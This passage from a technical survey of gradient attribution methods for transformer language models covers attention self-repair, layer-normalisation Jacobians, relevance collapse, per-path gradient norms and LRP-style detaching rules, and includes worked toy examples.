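To find out how often this happens, Edin and colleagues searched language models for rows of attention weights that approximately meet the proposition's conditions. A row is the set of weights that one head assigns from one receiving position. They ranked all attention weights by $a_j g_j$ and kept the rows that had a weight in the top 1 per cent and at least two weights above $\epsilon = 0.01$. They counted a row as self-repair if the standard deviation of $g$ across the positions above this threshold was less than a tenth of the mean. They found cases in every input, with an average of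 between 65 and 1,200 per input depending on the model and dataset.

These counts are reported without the total number of rows. A model with 16 layers of 32 heads produces about 172,000 rows when it reads 336 tokens, the average text length in one of the datasets, so even 1,200 cases would be only about 0.7 per cent of them. But the search considered only rows with an especially influential weight, which are the rows an explanation most needs to get right. Average text length also ranged from 78 tokens in one dataset to 1,184 in another. Longer texts have more rows to search, so part of the spread between 65 and 1,200 cases may reflect length. Edin and colleagues say that the thresholds serve only to produce a countable set of examples.

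Edin and colleagues also tested for self-repair with an intervention, which gives firmer support than the counts. In the cases they had found in Llama-3.2 1B on a fact-checking dataset, they removed the two largest scores in an attention row, first separately and then together. Removing both consistently had more effect than the sum of the separate effects, as expected if self-repair occurs.

An attribution should report this joint effect if the input change being considered would alter all the redundant scores, for instance by changing the query they share. If the change would alter only one of them, the attribution should report the small individual effect. Edin and colleagues assume that a change always reaches all the interacting scores, and call this assumption naive. The assumption is hard to check for an input token in a deep model, because the number of routes from the token to the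 scores in later layers grows exponentially with depth.

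## Inside layer normalisation: the standard-deviation path

Attention makes Gradient × Input attributions add up to the wrong total, and layer normalisation distorts the total even more. Its division by the standard deviation makes the attributions add up to almost zero, whatever the output is.

### The derivative of LayerNorm and RMSNorm

Take the vector $x$ at one position, with features $x_1, \dots, x_d$, and let $\mathbf{1}$ be a vector of ones. The core of LayerNorm is $y = (x - \mu\mathbf{1})/\sigma$. (The gain $\gamma$ only rescales the gradient before it gets to $y$, and the bias $\beta$ is a constant.) If $x$ changes by $dx$, then

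$$d\mu = \tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}^\top dx, \qquad d\sigma = \tfrac{1}{d}\, y^\top dx, \qquad dy = \tfrac{1}{\sigma}\big(dx - \mathbf{1}\,d\mu - y\,d\sigma\big).$$

The middle formula means that $\sigma$ grows when the features move further from their mean in the directions in which they already deviate. Substituting the first two formulas into the third gives the Jacobian, the matrix of all the derivatives:

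$$\frac{\partial y}{\partial x} = \frac{1}{\sigma}\Big(\underbrace{I}_{\text{direct}} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{d}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top}_{\text{through } \mu} - \underbrace{\tfrac{1}{d}\,y y^\top}_{\text{through } \sigma}\Big).$$

Trochelmann, Movahedi and colleagues (2026), in *KiteNorm*, derive the same matrix and prove that the part in brackets is an orthogonal projection when $\epsilon$ is negligible. It removes the components of a change along $\mathbf{1}$ and $y$ and leaves the rest alone. A change along $\mathbf{1}$ adds the same number to every feature, and a change along $y$ stretches all the deviations from the mean by the same factor. LayerNorm ignores both. *Geometric Interpretation of Layer Normalization and a Comparative Analysis with RMSNorm* (2024) describes the layer as removing the component along $\mathbf{1}$ and rescaling what is left to length $\sqrt{d}$. The result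 always lies on a sphere, so a small change in $x$ can only move it along the surface.

RMSNorm has no mean to subtract, so its Jacobian is $\frac{1}{r}\big(I - \frac{1}{d}yy^\top\big)$, with $y = x/r$.

Detaching $\sigma$ removes only the term $yy^\top/d$. The factor $1/\sigma$ remains, so a position with a large $\sigma$ still passes back a small gradient. The full gradient is a projection of the detached one, so it is never longer. The difference may be slight, since a gradient pointing in a random direction has only $1/d$ of its squared length along $y$. But it matters for Gradient × Input, which takes the dot product of the gradient with $x$, because $x$ is parallel to $y$ once its mean is subtracted.

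Layer normalisation averages over the features within each token, so the Jacobian for a whole text is block-diagonal, with one block per token, and normalisation moves no relevance between tokens. *Gradient Heterogeneity Complements Hessian Heterogeneity in Transformer Optimization* (2025) gives the Jacobian in this form. Ali and colleagues mistakenly call $d$ the number of tokens, but their algebra works for any index.

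### Relevance collapse

Multiplying $x$ by a positive number leaves $y$ unchanged, and therefore also any output $f$ computed from $y$. This is the case $k = 0$ of Euler's theorem, so the Gradient × Input attributions of all the features sum to zero:

$$x^\top \nabla_x f = 0.$$

The constant $\epsilon$ inside $\sigma$ makes the invariance slightly imperfect. Multiplying the Jacobian by $x$ gives $y\,(1 - \lVert y\rVert^2/d)$, and $\lVert y\rVert^2/d$ equals $\mathrm{Var}[x]/(\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x])$, which is just below 1. Hence

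$$\sum_c R(x_c) = \left(1 - \frac{\mathrm{Var}[x]}{\epsilon + \mathrm{Var}[x]}\right)\sum_c R(y_c),$$

which is Proposition 3.2 of Ali and colleagues. They treat centring and division separately and show that centring, being linear, conserves relevance, so all of the loss comes from the division. They call it a relevance collapse. (Mehri, Soleymani Baghshah and Pilehvar (2024), in *LibraGrad*, prove the same limit for vanishing $\epsilon$.) With a variance of 1 and $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, about one part in 100,000 survives. For RMSNorm the factor is the same, with the mean square of the features in place of the variance.

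For the input $x = (2, 0, -2)$, the mean is 0, $\sigma = \sqrt{8/3} = 1.633$, and the output is $y = (1.225, 0, -1.225)$. We want to explain the first output, $y_1$. The table splits the gradient of $y_1$ into its three terms. The last column shows how far $y_1$ falls when we set one feature to zero and rerun the layer.

| Feature | Direct | Through $\mu$ | Through $\sigma$ | Full gradient | Gradient × Input | Gradient × Input, $\sigma$ detached | Fall in output when set to zero |
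|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1 = 2$ | 0.612 | −0.204 | −0.306 | 0.102 | 0.204 | 0.816 | 0.518 |
| $x_2 = 0$ | 0 | −0.204 | 0 | −0.204 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| $x_3 = -2$ | 0 | −0.204 | 0.306 | 0.102 | −0.204 | 0.408 | −0.189 |
| Total | | | | | 0 | 1.225 | 0.328 |

The full gradient gives attributions that sum to zero, and detaching $\sigma$ restores the total of 1.225. However, only the full gradient gives $x_3$ the right sign. This feature lowers the mean, which raises $y_1$, but it also increases $\sigma$, which lowers $y_1$. Setting $x_3$ to zero raises the mean from 0 to 0.667 but shrinks $\sigma$ from 1.633 to 0.943, and $y_1$ rises to 1.414. The detached value of 0.408 is exactly how much $y_1$ would fall if $\sigma$ stayed at 1.633.

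Detaching the mean too would still give a total of 1.225 here, but only because the mean is zero. For $(3, 1, -1)$, which has the same $y$, the total would be 1.837 instead of 1.225, so conservation requires detaching $\sigma$ but not $\mu$.

Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline gives attributions that sum to the output without cutting any gradient path, but for a normalisation layer they depend on $\epsilon$, the constant that prevents division by zero. On the straight line from the zero vector to $x$, almost all of the rise in output happens near the start. With $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the output has already reached 1.20 at 1 per cent of the distance, and the attributions are 2.03, 0 and −0.80. With $\epsilon = 10^{-6}$ they are 2.26, 0 and −1.04, even though the output at $x$ is the same to five decimal places.

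### Where the collapse bites

Differentiating the two arrangements from the first section, with $J$ for the LayerNorm Jacobian and $F'$ for the derivative of a block, gives

$$\text{post-norm: } J\,(I + F'), \qquad \text{pre-norm: } I + F' J.$$

In a post-norm model, $J$ multiplies every gradient, including the one through the skip connection. Trochelmann and colleagues call $J$ a shared bottleneck and prove that it stretches any gradient by at most a factor of the largest gain in $\gamma$ divided by $\sigma$. As a result, the relevance of the vector entering the normalisation sums to zero at every position in every layer.

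What then arrives at the embeddings depends on the first attention block. If the attention weights are detached and there are no bias vectors, that block is linear, and the attributions of all the tokens in the text also sum to zero. If the gradient runs through the weights too, the covariance terms from attention are all that is left:

$$\sum_i R(x_i) = 2\sum_k \mathrm{Cov}_k(s, g),$$

where $k$ runs over the receiving positions (and over the heads) of the first layer. Individual tokens can still get large positive and negative scores, and their ranking may be informative. But the total reflects how the first layer's attention scores line up with its values, and has no fixed relation to the output.

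In pre-norm models, the identity matrix $I$ is a separate term that carries relevance past every normalisation except the last. However, rescaling the embedding of token $i$ leaves its normalised version unchanged, so nothing that the first attention block reads from this token can contribute to its Gradient × Input score. In a model with a single attention layer, earlier tokens reach the last position only through that block, so every token except the last scores zero (apart from a trace due to $\epsilon$), however much of its content the heads copy. This problem is only partial in deeper models, because higher blocks read a vector in which the embedding is one of several components, and scale invariance applies to the whole vector, not to each component. At the final normalisation, the attributions of the components of the last position's vector again sum to zero.

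Some models also normalise each query and key inside the attention heads, and there the standard-deviation path has the opposite effect on conservation. Stretching a normalised query changes nothing, so its Gradient × Input is zero, and the same goes for the keys. The covariance terms disappear, and the head conserves relevance without any detaching. Zhang, Wang and Lin (2026), in *The Gradient Difference Induced by Detaching the Denominator in QK Normalization*, work out what detaching does in this case. With $\hat q$ for the normalised query and $\delta$ for the gradient that arrives there, the detached gradient at $q$ exceeds the full one by

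$$\frac{\hat q^\top \delta}{\lVert q\rVert^2}\; q.$$

The quantity $\hat q^\top\delta$ is the rate at which the target changes when all the scores in the row grow in proportion, which is the covariance from the previous section. Detaching every denominator in such a model while leaving the attention scores attached would therefore bring back the terms that break conservation.

### Normalisation self-repair

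The division by $\sigma$ changes what happens when a part of the model is missing. At the final normalisation, the vector $x$ is the sum of the embedding and the outputs of all the heads and feed-forward blocks. Let $c$ be one of these components, let tildes mark centred vectors, and let $\lambda$ be the gradient of the logit at $y$. Leaving constant bias terms aside, the logit is $f = \lambda^\top y$, and the Jacobian gives

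$$R(c) = \underbrace{\frac{\lambda^\top \tilde c}{\sigma}}_{\text{direct effect}} - \; f \cdot \underbrace{\frac{\tilde c^\top \tilde x}{\lVert\tilde x\rVert^2}}_{\text{share of squared length}}.$$

The direct effect is what the component adds to the logit $f$ at the present $\sigma$. Detaching $\sigma$ leaves only this effect, while the full gradient also subtracts $f$ times the component's share in making $\sigma$ large. Direct effects sum to $f$ and shares sum to 1, so the full-gradient scores sum to zero. A large component with no direct effect on a positive logit can therefore receive a negative score, because it increases $\sigma$ and so shrinks the contributions of the components that do have an effect.

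Suppose two heads each write $(1, 0, -1)$, and nothing else contributes to $x = (2, 0, -2)$. Each head has a direct effect of 0.612 and a share of one half, so its score is $0.612 - 0.612 = 0$. This is the correct prediction for removing one head, which halves both $x$ and $\sigma$ and so leaves the output at 1.225.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, looked for this effect in trained models. They replaced a head's output with its output on unrelated text (resample ablation), and compared the change in the logit of the correct next token with the change in the head's direct effect. If $S$ and $S'$ are the divisors before and after, and nothing else downstream reacts, then

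$$\Delta \text{logit} = \Big(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\Big)\,\text{logit} + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta(\text{direct effect}).$$

The formula for $R(c)$ is the limit of this one for a small change, with the sign reversed. Even a ratio of 1.02 matters, because it multiplies the whole logit. With that ratio and a logit of 10, removing a head whose direct effect is 0.5 lowers the logit by only 0.31. Removing one whose direct effect is 0.1 raises it by about 0.1.

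The divisor usually shrinks. For a head in the last layer of the language model Pythia-160M, Rushing and Nanda examined the 2 per cent of a million tokens on which the head had its largest direct effect. The divisor shrank ($S/S' > 1$) on 91 per cent of these tokens under resample ablation, on 99 per cent when they substituted the head's average output, and on all of them when they substituted zeros. They suggest that the output of a head which strongly predicts the next token tends to point the same way as the outputs of the other components, so removing it shortens the sum, while a random replacement is unlikely to point that way. In another last-layer head, replacing the output with zeros sometimes raised the correct logit even though the head's direct effect was positive. No attention or feed-forward block in this model reads the output of a last-layer head, so the normalisation is the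 only possible cause.

It is harder to say how much of the compensation in general comes from normalisation. Rushing and Nanda give a figure of around 30 per cent, but describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and in another as a share of all self-repair, which is a different quantity. The calculation uses direct effects. Because the raw averages were too extreme to interpret, they set negative percentages to 0 and those above 100 to 100, then averaged over the top 2 per cent of tokens. They treat the figure as a sign that the effect exists rather than as a measurement of its size.

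### When the response of σ belongs in the answer

Whether to keep the standard-deviation path depends on what the attribution is for. An attribution meant to predict the model's output without a certain head, or with a slightly different word, needs to let $\sigma$ change, as it would when the model runs. Training also relies on the effect of small changes, in this case to the weights, and it works less well when the path is cut. In *Understanding and Improving Layer Normalization*, Xu, Sun and colleagues (2019) got worse results on six of eight datasets after detaching both $\mu$ and $\sigma$. For normalised queries, Zhang and colleagues explain that the detached gradient wrongly treats lengthening a query as a way to sharpen attention, although the forward pass divides out the extra length.

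Dividing up a logit that the model has already produced requires only the actual value of $\sigma$. At that value, the components' direct effects add up to the logit. The two heads above each supply half of the output, so scoring both at zero would be a strange description of how the output came about. The measures also differ in practice. *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time* compares them head by head in GPT-2 Small and finds no discrepancy once LayerNorm is removed.

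For a choice between two words, such as "are" and "is", the final $\sigma$ divides both logits by the same number, so (bias terms aside) it changes the size of the gap between them but not which is larger. Inside the network, however, $\sigma$ scales everything that a block reads, including the vectors that become queries and keys. A change in one component can therefore, through $\sigma$, make attention sharper or flatter and alter what the heads copy.

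Edin and colleagues defend freezing $\sigma$ on different grounds. They argue that an attribution should reflect what happens when interacting components change together, and point out that ordinary gradients underestimate importance because a larger contribution from one component scales down all the others. Freezing $\sigma$ gives the exact joint effect for the two heads, since removing both takes the output from 1.225 to 0, a drop equal to the sum of their direct effects. But if three heads shared the same vector equally, removing any two would leave the output at 1.225, while their direct effects add up to a loss of 0.816. The frozen $\sigma$ gives the right joint effect only if the change removes everything that points in the heads' shared direction.

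The full gradient does no better with large changes. It predicts that removing the whole vector $x$ won't change the output, when in fact the output falls to zero. This fits Neel Nanda's experience with attribution patching, which uses gradients to estimate the effect of replacing internal activations. In *Attribution Patching*, he reports that the approximation is decent for small pieces, such as the output of one head, but bad for the whole vector at a position.

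## Measuring a path by the gradient norm it delivers to the input

The formulas for a head and for a normalisation layer show which paths exist, but not how strong each one is in a trained model. An analyst can measure this by detaching some of the paths, backpropagating to the embeddings and comparing the norms of the gradients that arrive there, which takes only a few extra backward passes. The results are easy to misread because the norms for separate paths do not generally sum to the norm of the total gradient, and because a large gradient does not imply a large contribution.

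### Keeping a path or cutting it

Let $z$ stand for some intermediate variable, such as all the value vectors of one layer, and let $G$ be the full gradient of the output $f$ at the embeddings. Some routes from the embeddings to $f$ pass through $z$ and the others do not, so the gradient splits into two parts:

$$G = G_z + G_{\setminus z}.$$

The keep norm, $\lVert G_z \rVert$, is the length of the gradient when only the path through $z$ is open. The cut effect, $\lVert G \rVert - \lVert G_{\setminus z} \rVert$, is the fall in the gradient's length when only that path is closed. Both measures can be computed for a whole text or for one token. When they are computed for one token, $G$ contains only the gradient at that token's embedding.

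| Path | To cut it, detach | To keep only it, detach |
|---|---|---|
| Value | the values $v_j$ | the attention weights $a_{ij}$ |
| Key | the keys $k_j$ | the values and the queries |
| Query | the queries $q_i$ | the values and the keys |
| Standard deviation | $\sigma$ | the centred vector $x - \mu$ |

In a full layer, keeping one path also requires detaching the residual connection around the block, because the result would otherwise include the gradient that bypasses the block. The analyst can avoid most of this work by running one ordinary backward pass, reading off the gradient at $z$, and backpropagating only that gradient from $z$ to the embeddings. This gives $G_z$, and subtracting it from $G$ gives the cut gradient.

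The shortcut works for one layer at a time. The routes through the values of layer 10 may have used any path in layers 1 to 9, so $G_z$ describes only the last part of a route. Detaching the same variable in every layer is a different experiment. In a model with two layers, a route can pass through a value, a key or a query in each layer, or skip the attention block, which makes 16 kinds of route. Keeping only the value path, only the key path or only the query path in both layers, with the residual connections open, leaves 4 kinds each time. The route that skips both blocks is included in all three results, while six kinds, such as those that go through a value in the first layer and a query in the second, are missing from all of them.

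A query affects only its own position, so if an analyst keeps only the query path in every layer, no gradient moves between positions, and every token except the last gets exactly zero. Earlier words still influence later queries through the mixed routes, because lower layers copy their content to later positions. Cutting the queries in every layer removes that influence too, so a path can have a keep norm of zero and a large cut effect.

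The keep norm measures how strongly the output would react to a tiny change in the input if only this path passed the change on. The cut effect measures how much a map of gradient norms changes when a method ignores the path, so it is the relevant number for deciding whether to detach attention weights throughout a model.

### Why the norms do not add up

In the toy head with sources $x_1 = 1$ and $x_2 = -1$ and query $q = 1$, the gradient has three components, one for each input in the order $(x_1, x_2, q)$. The value path delivers $(0.881, 0.119, 0)$, the key path $(0.210, -0.210, 0)$ and the query path $(0, 0, 0.420)$. Their sum is the full gradient, $(1.091, -0.091, 0.420)$.

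| Path | Norm when kept alone | Total norm when cut | Cut effect | Projection share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value | 0.889 | 0.514 | 0.658 | 69.1% |
| Key | 0.297 | 0.983 | 0.189 | 18.1% |
| Query | 0.420 | 1.095 | 0.078 | 12.8% |
| Sum of the column | 1.606 | – | 0.925 | 100% |

The norm of the full gradient is 1.172. The keep norms add up to more than this, and the cut effects add up to less. The two measures also rank the paths differently, since the query path has a larger keep norm than the key path but a smaller cut effect. The query gradient falls on an input that the other paths do not reach, so it is perpendicular to their gradients and increases the total norm only a little. At $x_1$, the key gradient points the same way as the much larger value gradient and adds its full length to it.

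At $x_2$ the value path contributes 0.119 and the key path −0.210, so the total is −0.091. Cutting the key path raises the norm there from 0.091 to 0.119, and cutting the value path raises it to 0.210. An analyst who expects the norm to fall whenever a path closes would take this for a bug, but it follows from

$$\lVert G - G_z \rVert^2 = \lVert G \rVert^2 - 2\,G_z \cdot G + \lVert G_z \rVert^2.$$

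Cutting the path raises the gradient norm whenever $G_z \cdot G$ is less than half of $\lVert G_z \rVert^2$. The change in norm can lie anywhere between $-\lVert G_z \rVert$ and $+\lVert G_z \rVert$, so the cut effect can be near zero even when the path is strong. The norm of the *difference* between the full and cut gradients is safer to report, and for a single variable it equals the keep norm.

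For shares that do add up, one can project each part onto the total:

$$\text{share}_z = \frac{G_z \cdot G}{\lVert G \rVert^2}.$$

These shares sum to 1 whenever the parts sum to $G$. Each share is the fraction of the total's length that comes from that part, and it is negative when the part works against the total. When the parts nearly cancel, the shares become extreme. At $x_2$ alone they are −131 per cent for the value path and +231 per cent for the key path. These values are correct but poorly summarise a token with almost no gradient, so it helps to print the total norm next to the shares.

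For the normalisation layer with input $(2, 0, -2)$, the full gradient of the first output has norm 0.25. Keeping only the path through the standard deviation $\sigma$ gives a norm of 0.433, and cutting that path doubles the full norm to 0.5. Yet the path's projection share is exactly zero at the input of any normalisation layer (with $\epsilon$ negligible), because it delivers a gradient parallel to $y$ and the full gradient has no component in that direction. The path through $\sigma$ cancels the component parallel to $y$ that the other paths deliver. At the embeddings, the path's gradient and the full gradient may no longer be perpendicular, since they have passed through other layers.

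Cancellation also occurs in trained models. Do and Thai tested whether small changes in a token's vector grow or shrink in an attention block, and mapped the results over selected three-dimensional slices of directions in four language models. In all four maps, directions in which the query path alone or the key path alone would turn shrinkage into growth directly border directions in which the full block still shrinks the change. At such a border, the effects of the two paths cancel when combined, although either alone would be enough to cause growth. The maps cover changes travelling forward through one block, but the cross term has the same algebra for gradients.

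Norms do not add across heads either. *Emergent Structure in the Marginal Attention Space of Language Models* (Maiorca, Nelson and Locatello, 2026) compared the norm of the heads' summed value-path derivatives with the norm that perpendicular heads would produce. In four trained models, the measured norm was at most 17 per cent lower than the perpendicular one. The heads therefore neither reinforce nor cancel one another much, and sixteen equally strong heads would give a total norm about four times that of one head, not sixteen times.

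*Pretraining Transformers with Quantized Softmax in Attention* (2026) is a rare paper that labels the gradient norms it reports for separate paths as "norms, not additive shares". It trains language models with a coarsely rounded softmax whose calibration depends on a maximum and a minimum. At the attention scores, the norm of the gradient term through the maximum is 0.36 to 0.52 times that of the full gradient, while the norm of the term through the minimum is less than 0.01 times. The paper also reports the relative length of the error vector, which stays below 1 per cent when only the minimum's term is missing. Detaching both terms had not clearly raised the loss at an early checkpoint, but by a later one the loss was 0.118 higher in one run and 0.074 higher in another.

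### Measurements in language models

Hardly any published work detaches one path at a time in a trained language model and reports the gradient norm at the embeddings. The nearest studies leave all paths attached, measure the gradient with respect to the weights, or follow the gradient only partway down the network.

Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019), in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, measured norms at the input with all paths open. Their Hidden Token Attribution takes a hidden vector $e_j^l$, which is what the model has at position $j$ after layer $l$, and computes

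$$c_{i,j}^l = \frac{\lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_i \rVert}{\sum_k \lVert \partial e_j^l / \partial x_k \rVert}.$$

This is token $i$'s share of the summed gradient norms. It was measured in BERT-base, a 12-layer model that reads text in both directions, on 408 pairs of sentences with an average length of 58 tokens. The median share of the token at the same position as the hidden vector was 30.6 per cent after the first layer, 14.4 per cent at layer 6 and 10.7 per cent at the end. In the first three layers, a token always had the largest share in its own hidden vector, but this was untrue for 18 per cent of tokens by layer 6 and 30 per cent in the last two layers.

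A share of 10.7 per cent is large compared with an even split over 58 tokens, which would give each less than 2 per cent. Most of the remainder came from close neighbours. BERT's classification token was an exception. It drew mainly on the tokens around the border between the two sentences, as one might expect from a model trained to judge whether one sentence follows another.

The experiment does not separate the paths, but the formula for a head implies that in the first layer the query path reaches only the token at the receiving position. The share of the other tokens, about 69 per cent at the median, must therefore have arrived through their values and keys, though the split between the two is unknown. Because the shares are calculated by dividing by a sum of norms, they describe relative sensitivity, not the fraction of the hidden vector that consists of a given word.

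For the separate paths there is a theoretical result about untrained models. Noci, Anagnostidis and colleagues (2022), in *Signal Propagation in Transformers*, computed how the output $O$ of an attention layer responds to its weight matrices at random initialisation, assuming that attention is uniform. For $n$ Gaussian tokens of dimension $d$, with variance $\nu$ and correlation $\rho$ between any two tokens, the expected squared norms are

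$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\partial O}{\partial W_V} \right\rVert^2 = \nu\, d^2\,\big(1 + \rho(n-1)\big), \qquad \mathbb{E}\left\lVert \frac{\partial O}{\partial W_Q} \right\rVert^2 = \nu^3\, \frac{n-1}{n}\,(1-\rho)^2\, d\,(n+d).$$

The expression for keys is analogous to the one for queries. As tokens become more alike, the value gradient grows and the query gradient shrinks towards zero. With 50 tokens, 512 dimensions and unit variance, the two norms are about equal at $\rho = 0$, but at $\rho = 0.9$ the value norm is 65 times as large. The value gradient also depends linearly on the variance, while the query gradient depends on its cube. *Pay Attention to Attention Distribution* (2025) gives upper bounds with the same pattern. Its bounds for the query and key matrices grow with the cube of the input's norm, and its bound for the value matrix grows in proportion to the norm.

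These results are for parameter gradients and carry over only partly to input gradients. Both kinds of gradient start from the same signal at the query, $\partial f/\partial q_i$. Backpropagation multiplies this signal by the token vector $h_i$ to get the gradient for the matrix $W_Q$, and by $W_Q$ to get the gradient for the token. If the signal vanishes because all tokens are alike, both gradients vanish. However, the ratio of 65 and the powers of the variance do not transfer. At the input, the value term $a_{im}W_V$ does not depend on the size of the token vectors when the weights are fixed, while the key and query terms grow with the square of that size. Noci and colleagues also give a bound for the gradient at the layer's input, which consists of a constant for the value path plus a term that grows with the covariance of the tokens.

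*Attention Sinks Induce Gradient Sinks* (Chen, Lin and Yao, 2026) provides the clearest measurements of separate paths in large trained models. An attention sink is a token, usually the first in the text, that receives a large share of the attention although it carries little information. Chen, Lin and Yao measured the gradient of the training loss at the normalised input of each attention block, in models they trained themselves and in Qwen2.5-7B, Qwen3-8B, Llama-3.1-8B and GLM-4-9B. The gradient norm at the first token was typically 10 to 100 times the average over the next 31 tokens. They call this a gradient sink.

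In a model with a billion parameters they also compared the gradients at the queries, keys and values. Both the key and the value gradients had a sharp peak at the first token, and the peak for values was several times as high. The query gradient there was exactly zero, because the first token can attend only to itself and its attention weight is 1 whatever its query. The value peak follows from how attention distributes gradients. With $\lambda_t$ for the gradient that arrives at the head's output at position $t$,

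$$\frac{\partial \mathcal{L}}{\partial v_s} = \sum_{t \ge s} a_{ts}\, \lambda_t,$$

so a token to which every later position attends collects a contribution from each of them. The key gradient has the additional factor $g_{ts} - \bar g_t$, which is close to zero when the sink takes nearly all the attention. This may be why the key peak is lower.

One should not expect a factor of 10 to 100 when explaining a single prediction. The training loss sums over the predictions at all positions, whereas an attribution usually starts from one logit at the last position. In the top layer, the gradient of that logit passes through only one row of attention weights. Chen and colleagues also summed the gradients over a batch of texts before taking norms. If the first token's gradients are similar in every text and those at other positions point in different directions, this summation itself enlarges the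 ratio.

The peak also changes before it reaches the embeddings. The first token's vector in the middle layers is often enormous, and RMSNorm divides the gradient by the root mean square of that vector. Chen and colleagues found that the normalisation compressed the gradient most at the positions where the attention branch amplified it most. After the gradient from the residual connection was added, the norm had usually changed little across the block. They argue that models learn the enormous vectors partly because of this compression. To test this, they trained a model of 0.3 billion parameters with a detach construction that leaves the values unchanged but weakens the gradient through small ones. The attention sinks largely remained, and the first token's vectors became much smaller. This is good evidence that the value path's gradient shapes training, but not that it is important for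 an explanation.

Several papers treat the value path as the main one without measuring the others. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* (2026) calls it "one dominant pathway" and acknowledges that the exact gradient has further terms through keys and queries. *AlphaToken* (2026) drops the score path because its formula contains the factor $1/\sqrt{d_k}$. This argument is weak because the formula also contains the query. A query whose components have variance 1 has a length of about $\sqrt{d_k}$, which cancels the factor.

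Chowdhury (2026), in *Lost in the Middle at Birth*, has better support, but only for untrained models, where random queries and keys make attention nearly uniform and the score path negligible. Position $i$ then gives weight $1/i$ to itself and to each earlier position. Writing $M$ for the matrix of these weights and $\alpha$ for the strength of the attention block relative to the residual connection, the influence of token $j$ on the last token $L$ after $H$ layers is proportional to the entry $(N^H)_{Lj}$ of

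$$N^H = \big((1-\alpha) I + \alpha M\big)^H.$$

This theory uses only the value path in every layer, and it predicts large gradient norms at the start and the very end of a text and small ones in between. In an untrained Qwen2-0.5B with 24 layers and 2,048 tokens, the measured norms of the full gradient had a rank correlation of 0.99 with the prediction. The trained model kept the broad shape but added sharp peaks. In texts that Chowdhury pieced together from 300-token excerpts, the peaks lay where the excerpts joined. Learned attention weights could produce these peaks through the value path, but the score path could also produce them, and the norm of the full gradient doesn't show which is responsible.

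For a trained model, Maiorca and colleagues compared the norm of the full derivative at each token with an estimate from the value path, calculated by multiplying the attention the token receives by the length of the vector each head copies from it. After they removed the effect of position, the rank correlation in Qwen2.5-0.5B averaged 0.635 over 85 documents. Leaving out the length of the copied vectors lowered it to 0.534. These correlations are only limited evidence that the value path dominates, because gradient norms from Mamba and RWKV-4, language models without any attention, agreed with the attention-based scores about as well as those of a transformer did. Part of the correlation must therefore come from the text, in which some words matter to any good predictor.

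### From a large norm to a large contribution

A path's gradient norm, even measured perfectly, does not show how much the path contributed to the output. In the saturated toy head with $q = 5$, the query determines the entire output, but the gradient at the query is 0.0002 and the value path's norm is almost exactly 1. The query therefore appears to hardly matter by either norm measurement or by projection share. *Echo* (2026) proves for a general head that concentrated attention suppresses the query gradient in this way. A small norm on the key or query path is therefore not enough to tell whether the path made no difference or completely determined the output.

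Cancellation leads to the opposite error. At $x_2$ in the toy head with $q = 1$, the key path has a norm of 0.210, but setting $x_2$ to zero lowers the output by only 0.031, because the effect through its value opposes the effect through its key. The norm is correct for the key path but misleading as a measure of the token's overall influence. Normalisation self-repair produces the reverse mismatch, where a component has a large direct effect but almost no gradient.

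The gradient norm also ignores the size of the vector that the gradient multiplies, an objection that *Attention is Not Only a Weight* (2020) raises against gradient-based analyses of attention. When the first token is an attention sink, for example, the value path's gradient there is large because so many positions attend to it. But Chen and colleagues found, as others had before, that the token's value vector is unusually short, so the heads copy little from it. *Contribution Weights* (2026) likewise reports that what a sink token adds to a head's output depends mostly on the length and direction of its value vector, rather than on how much attention it gets.

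Normalisation makes the problem of size worse. Doubling the vector $(2, 0, -2)$ to $(4, 0, -4)$ leaves the output of LayerNorm unchanged but halves the gradient, from 0.25 to 0.125. If token embeddings reach the rest of the model only through a normalisation layer, a short embedding gets a longer gradient than a long one pointing in the same direction, though both have the same effect. Gradient norms are therefore comparable between tokens only if their embeddings have similar lengths. The choice of norm can also change which gradient counts as longer. Hidden Token Attribution uses Euclidean length, while *Explaining How Transformers Use Context to Build Predictions* (2023) uses the sum of absolute values. The gradient $(3, 4)$ is shorter than $(5, 1)$ by the first definition and longer by the second.

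The gradient norm has no sign. This did not matter to Brunner and colleagues, who only wanted to know how much of each input goes into a hidden vector. They call Gradient × Input the natural choice for measuring evidence for or against a decision. The contrastive gradient norm also has no sign. It is the length of the gradient of the difference between two logits, such as those of "has" and "have". Swapping the two words reverses the gradient but does not change its length, so a token that favours "has" gets the same score as one that favours "have" equally strongly.

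## Methods that cut or rescale paths, and the argument for them

Several attribution methods fix in advance how much of each path to include in an explanation. They leave the forward pass unchanged and need only one or two passes through the network. All the methods below cut the standard-deviation path. CP-LRP, LibraGrad and ALTI-Logit also cut the attention-score path, while AttnLRP and GIM keep a rescaled version of it.

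### CP-LRP: detaching as a propagation rule

Ali and colleagues built CP-LRP by extending LRP's rule for linear layers to attention and normalisation. If the attention weights are constants, a head is a linear layer with the weights $a_{ij}$. For each component of the vectors, the rule becomes

$$R(v_j) = \sum_i \frac{a_{ij}\, v_j}{o_i}\, R(o_i).$$

Queries and keys receive no attribution. Normalisation is also linear when $\sigma$ is held constant, and the factor $1/\sigma$ cancels out of its rule because it scales each input's share and the total equally.

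Ali and colleagues point out that nobody has to program these fractions. Detaching the attention weights and $\sigma$ and then computing Gradient × Input gives the same numbers. Arras and colleagues wrote out a full set of proofs. The main one begins with a linear layer, $z_j = \sum_i z_i w_{ij} + b_j$, and supposes that the relevance of each output is its value times the gradient arriving there, $R_j = z_j \delta_j$. Backpropagation gives each input the gradient $\delta_i = \sum_j w_{ij}\delta_j$. Multiplying by $z_i$ and substituting $\delta_j = R_j / z_j$ yields

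$$z_i \delta_i = \sum_j z_i w_{ij}\,\delta_j = \sum_j \frac{z_i w_{ij}}{z_j}\, R_j,$$

which is the LRP rule without the stabiliser $\epsilon$. So if relevance equals value times gradient at the top of a layer, it does so at the bottom too. At the network's output the gradient is 1 and the relevance is $f$, so the equality holds there, and it carries down through every linear layer to the embeddings. Detached heads, detached normalisations and residual additions all count as linear layers. The gradient version even has a small advantage, since it never divides by $z_j$ and needs no stabiliser when $z_j$ is close to zero.

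Activation functions need one more detachment. LRP passes relevance through an activation $g(z)$ unchanged, and a gradient reproduces this if the code computes

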